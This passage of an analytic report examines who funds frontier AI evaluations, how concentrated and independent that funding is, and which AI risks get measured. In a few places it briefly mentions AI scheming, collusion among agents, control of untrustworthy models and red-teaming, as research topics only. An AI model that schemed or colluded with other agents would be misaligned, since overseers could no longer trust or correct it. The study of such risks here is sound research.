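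These findings are compatible with Myers's. Economists usually have no laboratory to re-equip, and a researcher with several projects under way loses little by dropping one. Myers also measured how much money it takes to draw researchers into a topic, whereas Rohner and colleagues measured how many avoided one when they felt threatened. A patron can probably drive researchers away from a topic much more easily than it can attract them.

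Premise 1 therefore has good support, at least for patrons that make large changes. The stem-cell restrictions and the flagged words both changed what exposed researchers wrote about, compared with less exposed researchers. The claim that patrons steer mainly through entry and exit is more tentative, because it combines evidence about price from medicine with evidence about departures from physics and engineering. None of these studies measured both routes in the same field.

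### What carries over to AI evaluation

The entry of new researchers probably matters more in AI evaluation than in medicine. The field is young, so much of its future workforce has yet to join. It is also small. If the dedicated outside workforce is about 300 people, a patron who pays for 30 new evaluators of one risk increases it by a tenth. Newcomers can also start sooner, because many evaluations need programming skills and access to a model rather than a decade of training.

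Myers's price probably does not apply to AI evaluation. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory can cost more than $100,000, while an evaluator who tests models for hacking skills can often test them for something else with the same computers. Patrons of AI evaluation may therefore be able to redirect established evaluators as well as recruit new ones. The price would be closer to Myers's for work such as the Cambridge biology trial, which needed a laboratory and people who knew how to run one. If redirection is generally cheap, it should also be easier to revive work on a neglected risk than on a neglected branch of physics, provided some patron wants to pay for it.

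Other patrons mattered a great deal in the older fields. Stem-cell researchers had foreign partners, and some scientists who lost federal grants found private money. An outside AI evaluator who loses a philanthropic grant may find few funders other than the developers whose models it tests. A developer's control over access and publication could then matter as much as a drug company's control over patents, though patents themselves would matter little. Evaluators who leave may also join a developer, as many young scientists who lost military funding went to industry. They could keep measuring risks there, but the developer would decide which ones.

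## Who pays for frontier AI evaluations

No public register lists the funding for AI evaluation. Testing premise 2, that this funding comes from a few linked sources, therefore requires piecing together information from system cards, evaluators' donor lists and developers' announcements.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, is the most systematic attempt to trace who pays for these evaluations. It linked the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the bodies that ran them and to those bodies' funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per system card, and the same outside evaluators tend to appear in different developers' cards. Some of them receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropies, companies and governments funds the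 outside work, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated at random.

The funding of almost any field would look more concentrated than a random draw, though, because funders differ in size and often return to grantees they know. The test makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show whether funding for AI evaluation is more concentrated than funding for, say, drug testing.

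The mapping also covers only the tests that developers chose to cite, and the survey of Character.AI users would probably not appear in any system card. The count of 519 gives an automatically marked quiz the same weight as an eight-week laboratory trial. The funding data include only what evaluators and funders disclose. This could mislead in either direction, because the undisclosed money might come from one large anonymous donor or from hundreds of small ones.

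### Counting funders and counting fortunes

A list of funders shows little about concentration unless it includes how much each one gives. The effective number of funders accounts for these amounts. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the money. Economists use this sum, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If all funders give the same amount, the effective number equals the actual number of funders, and it falls as the shares become less equal.

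| Funding shares | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.44 | 2.3 |

The last row has the same four funders as the row above it, but the 40% funder and one of the others draw on the same fortune. Counting those two as one reduces the effective number of funders from about 3.6 to about 2.3, although the amounts given are unchanged and the evaluator's website still lists all four names.

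For comparison, DARPA supplied 73% of federal AI research money in 1984, so the effective number of federal funders was below 1.9, no matter how many other agencies supplied the rest.

The calculation depends on what counts as one funder, which is often unclear in practice. Two foundations with separate fortunes, for example, may hire from the same circle and take the same advice. Such foundations are only partly independent, so it is more honest to calculate the number both ways, counting them as one funder and as two, and report the range.

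### Coefficient Giving and the evaluators it supports

Critics of concentration usually begin with Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack essay, says it recommends where roughly a third of AI safety funding goes. That figure is best treated as a rough estimate. It covers all of AI safety, not just evaluation, and the total is hard to calculate because some donors do not publish their grants. Even if the figure is right, a third is not an overwhelming share. If thousands of small, independent donors supplied the rest, the effective number of funders would be about nine.

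Coefficient Giving's position is much clearer at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50.1 million in gifts with stated amounts from June 2022 to October 2026. A single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 made up nearly half of the total. The page states amounts for eight donors, but the effective number of donors is 1.1.

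That number somewhat overstates Epoch AI's dependence, because it excludes small donations, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, and contract income. Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office and the British government, among others, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so its savings grow when the industry does well.

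About 93% of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch AI came as general support, not tied to a topic, so Epoch AI can choose most of its own questions. The exceptions include $2.7 million to track data centres and $70,000 to improve a mathematics benchmark. Coefficient Giving influences the field mainly by choosing to help an organisation with Epoch AI's interests grow, the kind of selection Holman and Bruner describe. Epoch AI mostly studies what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Studies of harm to users are at most a small part of its work.

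METR lists a much broader set of supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, several other foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AISI. The list does not name Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others". In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. METR gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot calculate its effective number of funders, which could be as low as two or as high as ten.

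The same funders recur across quite different projects. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both supported METR and Epoch AI, and Schmidt Sciences has also supported the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo. The Packard Foundation helped fund METR and the Cambridge biology trial, and Sentinel Bio helped fund Epoch AI and the same trial. This fits the pattern in the ICML mapping, although a handful of overlaps is expected when few foundations are interested in a subject.

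METR's list also includes pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden. A pooled fund collects money from many donors, and a small staff decides where it goes. This makes an evaluator less vulnerable to one donor losing interest, but the fund adds only one judgement about which risks matter, however many people contribute.

Having few donors can matter more when there are also few evaluators. If one organisation does most of the outside testing for a risk, a funder that stops supporting it may, even unintentionally, end most of that testing.

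### Wealth that depends on AI companies

Much of the philanthropy in this field has some connection to the companies being evaluated. Coefficient Giving's main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune came from Facebook. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025.

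Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, has published unusually specific funding figures. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was unrestricted, and none came from the companies themselves. Staff who work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in it cannot evaluate its systems, and Transluce holds no equity in any AI developer.

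How concentrated Transluce's funding is depends on whether one counts donors or sources of wealth. If 32 Anthropic employees had each given 1% of its revenue, they would add only 0.0032 to the sum of squared shares. If they were counted as one source because their wealth depends on the same company, they would add 0.1024. Transluce's effective number of funders could then be no higher than about nine, even if everybody outside the two companies gave tiny, unrelated sums. The published percentages may also understate the connection, because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier and kept their shares would not count.

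The sums could soon become much larger. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KQED, says that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If the company's pledge covers 5% of all its shares, it would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation, and one-thousandth of that would pay for nearly 40 trials like the one in Cambridge.

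These pledges are not yet grants, and all of the money might go to other causes, such as malaria or schools. Its value could also fall with share prices. But current funding for AI evaluation is so small that even a modest share of the gifts could change who pays for it.

That would widen the funding base in one sense, because Anthropic's founders have a different fortune from Coefficient Giving's backers, but their judgement may be less different. KQED reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remembers a car ride as a doctoral student with Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, when they discussed how to investigate which charitable causes could do the most good. Coefficient Giving grew out of much the same question.

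A charity that holds Anthropic shares also has an incentive to avoid funding damning evaluations, because they might lower the share price and leave it with less to give. Transferring shares from a person to a charity removes the personal profit, but the charity's budget still depends on the price until it sells. The incentive may be weak in practice, since a donor who mainly wanted the shares to rise would have little reason to pay for safety tests.

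### Developers as customers

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. This includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing whether they follow their developers' intentions and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years.

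Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, four times the total on Epoch AI's list of donors since 2022. This is an expected investment rather than a fee, and some of it may pay for training or software. Still, if spending on this scale goes ahead, developers could overtake philanthropists as the main funders of outside evaluation.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had earlier announced that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get the tool and that the two companies would sell a joint service to help other businesses adopt AI.

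Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, which is an advantage over a small nonprofit with one client, but it has its own reasons to want Anthropic's products to sell. On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears to fail.

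Anthropic also works with METR, which it does not pay. If Accenture and METR have similar access to Anthropic but examine different risks, the difference might be due to who pays them, although they also differ in expertise and in what their staff care about.

The best-documented example of a developer commissioning a test is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It measures ability rather than risk, but it shows what a funder can get besides the results. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the organization approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and it could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI set aside to test models independently.

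Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it cannot share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not yet have permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch AI has since admitted that it should have been more open with them and has promised to disclose sponsors from the start.

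Even if nobody cheated, a rival developer could reasonably doubt a comparison based on problems that OpenAI owned and had seen. The 50 withheld solutions reduce that concern, but they do not change who decided that hard mathematics was worth an expensive benchmark. Epoch AI already wanted to build one, so the topic was not simply OpenAI's choice, but OpenAI's money meant that this idea went ahead while others that Epoch AI or its competitors may have had did not.

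The law may lead developers to fund more evaluation work. A developer that has to hire an auditor every year, as Illinois now requires, would normally choose and pay the auditor. Compliance audits differ from risk research, but they may draw on the same small workforce.

### Governments

Governments have their own evaluators and also pay nonprofits. AISI funds METR, and METR receives a small part of its income from a contract to help the EU AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Tax revenue depends little on Anthropic's share price, so governments are the most obvious source of money independent of both AI companies and the philanthropists who have invested in them. But governments have interests too. A government may want its country's AI industry to grow, and a new minister can change an institute's mandate. Brundage and colleagues count only a small number of government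 agencies in the field, so governments add only a few funders.

### METR's rules and Anthropic's redactions

METR has gone further than most evaluators to keep out AI companies' money, and its rules have become stricter. In an older fundraising post, METR said it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. It was open to donations from their employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By the second half of 2026, it had stopped accepting these donations. METR's *Why donate?*, which describes work published in May 2026, says that METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies.

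The phrase "at the direction of" seems to cover an employee who gives through a charitable account in someone else's name. It is less clear whether it covers an employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. The wording does not mention former employees. The rule is still much stricter than Transluce's. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, could not give METR anything while they work there. METR competes for staff with companies that pay extremely well, and the rule bars donations from those companies' newly rich employees, who are among the people most likely to want to support it.

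METR does accept free use of the companies' models, in the form of tokens. It calls these donations of computing "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It does not state their market value, so it is hard to judge how much METR would have to cut back without them.

The more important dependence is on access. Charnock and colleagues observed in September 2026 that most outside evaluators had never had access to developers' live internal systems. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and a workspace but can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

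METR used the access, without payment from Anthropic, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

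Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors and perhaps make the race between them more dangerous. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

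Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic had more formal power over this review than over the later one but used less of it, probably because the reviewers, who had seen only the company's internal risk report, had less to reveal. As evaluators get deeper access, they are likely to learn more that a company wants to keep secret, and the power to redact becomes more important.

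There is little sign that Anthropic used this power to dictate METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it disagrees with the company in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

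The redactions mainly hinder other researchers, who cannot check the hidden evidence, reinterpret it or use it to design a better test. That matters because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the general argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent", with no settled methods, and argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Oceanographers had a similar problem with the Navy's classified data, although the Navy had paid for that data.

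Only Anthropic can let METR see Anthropic's internal records, so more donors would not reduce METR's dependence on Anthropic for that access. The same is true of any evaluator that needs a developer's internal records.

### The dispute over independence

Joe Bak-Coleman, the lead author of the studies of industry influence on social media research, thinks the evaluators' independence is largely nominal. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the twelve organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum and traces their links to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into AI safety. The argument runs as follows:

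1. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities.
2. Those charities set up organisations that present themselves as independent evaluators.
3. Staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.
4. Independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see an evaluator as free from undue influence.
5. A reasonable outsider who knew all this would trust the evaluations less.

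One example is Page Hedley, the chief executive of the forum member Guidelight, who worked at OpenAI and then at Longview Philanthropy. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to Transluce. For the fourth step, Bak-Coleman uses the test in METR's own policy of whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in an assessment if they knew every potential conflict. Bak-Coleman then asks readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity funded by oil investors paying for the environmental inspectors.

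Bak-Coleman expects supporters to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold their shares, but argues that individual motives are irrelevant because the issue is the structure and whether the public has reason to trust it.

The first three steps are fairly well supported, although the second is too sweeping. Bak-Coleman acknowledges exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and METR's supporters include Pew and a British government institute. The fifth step is the weak one because it is a claim about what people would think, supported by an analogy rather than by asking them. The comparison with oil has the same weakness as the one with the Navy, since many AI safety donors give because they fear AI. Their money could still bias the field, but more probably towards the dangers they believe in than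 towards reassuring results.

People involved in the forum sent Bak-Coleman its standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, in reply. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, was not persuaded. The standard's employment question covers only whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, and METR could still correctly answer no. However, Bak-Coleman knew about the talks because METR had disclosed them in the report. Bak-Coleman also points out that Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026, had taken investment from Anthropic in 2025. It is not known whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

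The evaluators and Anthropic define independence more narrowly, leaving out the kind of link Bak-Coleman complains about. The AI Evaluator Forum letter rules out ownership or governance by frontier companies and payments that depend on the findings, and it calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering result. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce could meet the forum's conditions even though nearly a third of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees.

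Both sides may be right about different things. The narrow definition addresses result bias, and a rule against payments that depend on the findings is sensible protection against it. But it offers hardly any protection against agenda capture, because a donor who controls no findings can still decide which evaluators exist. Shared wealth, advisers and former colleagues matter a good deal when judging the risk of agenda capture.

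Other critics reach a similar verdict from different beliefs. Bak-Coleman calls the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity a crank claim. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes the risk of extinction very seriously, but it too denies that evaluators are independent of AI companies. It objects that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody proves a particular system dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it safe. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism while the White House and others were looking for evaluators they could trust. These critics would disagree about which risks evaluators neglect, so their agreement about independence is not evidence that any particular risk is neglected.

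Premise 2 is better supported on the links between funders than on the number of funders. The shared donors, the gifts from AI employees and the movement of staff are all on the public record. The number is harder to establish because Epoch AI's near-total reliance on one philanthropy may not be typical and METR does not publish the size of its gifts. If the larger evaluators published the share of their income that comes from each donor, as Transluce has done for AI company employees as a group, anyone could quickly calculate the effective number of funders in the field.

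## Which risks are measured and which are not

Premise 3 is that some AI risks are measured more than others. Nobody keeps a register of evaluations, so researchers have counted what they could find, such as developers' reports, conference papers and published audits. Each count covers a different part of the field, and the counts differ on which risks get the most attention.

### What developers report and what outsiders test

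In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind, reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023 and found three gaps. Most evaluations covered only text, while four covered audio and none covered video. Some risks had few tests or none, particularly malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Most tests also measured only a model's outputs, not how people use the system or how it affects society.

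Some of this is out of date. Malicious use had few tests in 2023, but by the summer of 2025 it was the subject of the Cambridge biology trial. Other gaps reported in older reviews may also have closed since those reviews were published.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* has newer figures for part of the field. They are based on 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after a model's release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders, all collected between July and October 2025. The study scored each report and source from 0 to 3 on each of seven kinds of social impact: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the results.

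| | Developers' reports with nothing on the topic | Outside evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, violent or otherwise sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

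The last column counts each model separately, so a paper that tests ten models adds ten.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations scored 2.64. This comparison favors outside evaluations, because a developer that reported nothing scored 0, while an outside paper was included only if it evaluated something relevant. The scores also reflect how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test is.

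Sensitive content had about nine times as many outside evaluations as privacy. Reporting on environmental impact has nearly disappeared, falling from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias fell less steadily, to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, before recovering to 1.09 in the third. One unusually careful developer can move a quarterly average based on so few models, but Meta, Google and Anthropic also each reported less over successive releases.

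These figures leave out the dangers that frontier developers emphasise most. The researchers excluded reports that developers produced with AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because those dealt with subjects such as biological weapons. They also excluded effects on society as a whole, such as inequality. The study therefore shows that coverage of social impacts is uneven, but not whether they get less attention than catastrophic risks.

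### Where the work on catastrophes appears

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,182 papers on AI safety, defined narrowly as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and 4,226 on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

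Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended). Of the safety papers, 93.8% used automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of the ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers.

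Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know whether safety research considers harm to Black people. They found no safety paper that named Black communities in its abstract. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions place most work on social bias under ethics. However, they recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately, and only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others had found that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English.

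Catastrophic risks also received little attention, with only 28 papers (1.3% of the safety total) on scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and the control of untrustworthy models. Someone who read only these conference papers would think that researchers neglect biological weapons, although system cards give them a lot of attention.

Much of the work on catastrophic risk comes from organisations that often publish on their own websites. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) is useful here because its collection of safety research includes papers from a list of 35 laboratories, among them METR, Redwood Research and AISI. Developers' own writing also leans towards safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examines 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications, and finds that safety and risk dominate both while ethics is marginal. However, these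 findings are based on word counts, and a company can write about safety often without measuring much.

The 28 papers suggest that few studies of catastrophic risk go through peer review at the main conferences. Someone who thinks these risks matter more than any other could reasonably see that as a kind of neglect, even if developers run many tests for them.

### Companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, and left research on ethics and bias largely to the universities.

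Strauss and colleagues also searched for words associated with risks in actual use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers with these words made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers contained words about influence on behaviour, such as "addictive" or "persuasion", and none dealt with addiction or relationships between people and chatbots.

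The difference between 4% and 6% is small, so on this measure universities neglected these risks almost as much as companies did. They differ more on some subjects. The universities produced a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities, so the companies' choice of topics probably influences other researchers more than their number of papers suggests.

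Published papers may understate what companies know, because companies can study how people use their products and keep the results to themselves.

### Many tests can still measure a risk badly

Bias is among the risks with the most tests, but many of those tests are narrow. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of toxic content and unfair representation, and 23% of them measured bias by checking whether a model associated jobs with men or women. Far fewer looked at age, religion, disability or nationality. Two popular tests, Winogender and WinoBias, originally checked whether a program could work out who a pronoun referred to. Other researchers then reused them as general tests of social bias and applied the same idea to image models.

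Health evaluations have a similar problem. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model could score 90% on a benchmark of mostly low-risk questions and still be untested on an elderly patient's complicated list of medicines or a conversation with a suicidal teenager. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the topic look better covered, but doctors would learn little more from the results.

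Even a good test measures only part of a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk". A model's score on a hacking test, for example, does not measure how many criminals will use the model or how well their targets can defend themselves. The number of tests for a risk is therefore a rough guide to whether that risk is neglected. It is most reliable when it is close to zero, but even then researchers in another field may be studying the risk.

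### Deskilling and dependence

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI safety research has overlooked deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising) and addiction to AI systems. They searched the technical documents of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025 and found much less about these risks than about toxic content, weapons or cybersecurity. Among roughly 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found ten on threats to cognition and mental health. They found only two on addiction and none on deskilling.

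Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and searches limited to AI conferences miss studies of human abilities, which psychologists, doctors and education researchers often publish elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves review about a dozen studies of people. In one, MIT researchers worked with OpenAI to follow nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks, and those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This result is an association, like the one in the Character.AI survey, but the study shows that a developer has helped to measure dependence.

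The experiments on skills give stronger evidence of causation, but most are very short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people who did mathematics or reading tasks. After 10–15 minutes of AI help, people did worse and gave up more easily when they worked without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, suggests that later performance depends more on how much people keep thinking for themselves than on how often they ask for help.

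Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. The working paper estimates that students who took up AI got better homework marks but worse marks in closed-book exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the effect.

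The best-known evidence from a workplace concerns colonoscopy. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided procedures before routine AI assistance began and 22.4% afterwards. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

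We still lack studies that follow AI users for years and compare them with similar people who do not use AI. Children and older people also need more study. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers test systems as if every user were a typical adult, although the youngest and oldest people are the most vulnerable.

An informed public would probably want dependence measured more than it is. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a report that about 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work by mid-2025, and people increasingly ask chatbots for personal advice and company. But this is a guess about what the public wants, since people's use of a product does not show which risks they would pay to measure. It is less clear whether dependence is neglected relative to its expected harm. A small loss of skill could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of people, but nobody knows how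 large the loss is after several years, or whether it lasts.

### Effects on workers

Labour economists study job losses from AI with employment data and field experiments, so the risk can look neglected to someone who reads only AI research. No one could predict from a system card how many translators will lose work, because that depends on employers, prices and customers as well as on the model. Rauh and colleagues recommend using the economists' methods in safety evaluation. Researchers also run trials in companies, such as one that Chalkidis and Søgaard describe with almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants did better on data science tasks with AI but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills involved.

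Counts of AI papers can't show whether economists do enough research on how AI affects workers. Missing evidence would include what happens to people after they lose a job to AI, and whether young workers still get the practice they need to become experts. An informed public would surely want both studied, but that alone doesn't show neglect, because economists may already devote a large share of their effort to them.

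Nearly all the developers' reports in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* omitted the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content, and outsiders had not filled the gap. Academics have studied the subject (Silva and Oduro counted 58 papers on labour and data work among the 4,226 on ethics), but they generally lack the developers' records. The missing facts are basic: how many people do this work, where they live, what they earn and how disturbing material affects them.

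People would probably want at least those facts, and if so, this gap counts as neglect by the informed-public baseline. Estimating the expected harm would require the same missing numbers. The total harm may be small compared with other AI risks, but a lack of data is no reason to conclude that it is.

### Deployment in poorer countries

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments from the past decade of AI systems deployed in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, in areas such as welfare, health and policing. The paper found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean under its strict definition, which requires an independent examination of a particular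 system. Looser evaluations do exist there, including some by Galdon Clavell and Magaard.

A model's flaws can go unnoticed when an audit of it is not published. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for risk, so that local offices could decide whom to help first. The model's reported score for ranking children was 0.94 out of 1, but at the threshold that triggered an alert, it missed about one in four of the children who entered a protection programme that separated them from their families. It also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its training data included none. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

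A test of a frontier model would not find faults like these, because they came from local records and from decisions about how to use the score. Good evaluations of the leading American and Chinese models therefore cannot replace audits of the systems that poorer countries use, many of which are older and simpler.

The comparison with 234 algorithms has weaknesses. Some of those systems may no longer be in use, and there is little public information about any of them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also write for Eticas, an auditing organisation that carried out several of the evaluations they count and would benefit from more demand for audits. Instead of counting audits in richer countries the same way, they cite 524 British firms that sell AI assurance, which is weak evidence of how many British government systems have been audited.

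Even so, there is a fairly strong case that these systems are neglected relative to the harm they can be expected to cause. They already influence decisions about children, patients and welfare claimants, and the few published audits found serious faults. In Brazil, for example, when a hospital system flagged patients aged 18 to 39 as high-risk, it was correct for 68% of the men but only 39% of the women. Even a few more audits a year would greatly increase what is known. It is less certain that these systems are audited less, relative to their use, in poorer countries than in richer ones.

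### Interactions among AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and companies increasingly run many of them at once. Agents that are safe alone might collude, or might all fail in the same way because they share a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both concerns and says empirical evidence about them is still limited. Silva and Oduro counted 19 papers on multi-agent safety, less than 1% of the safety papers they counted overall.

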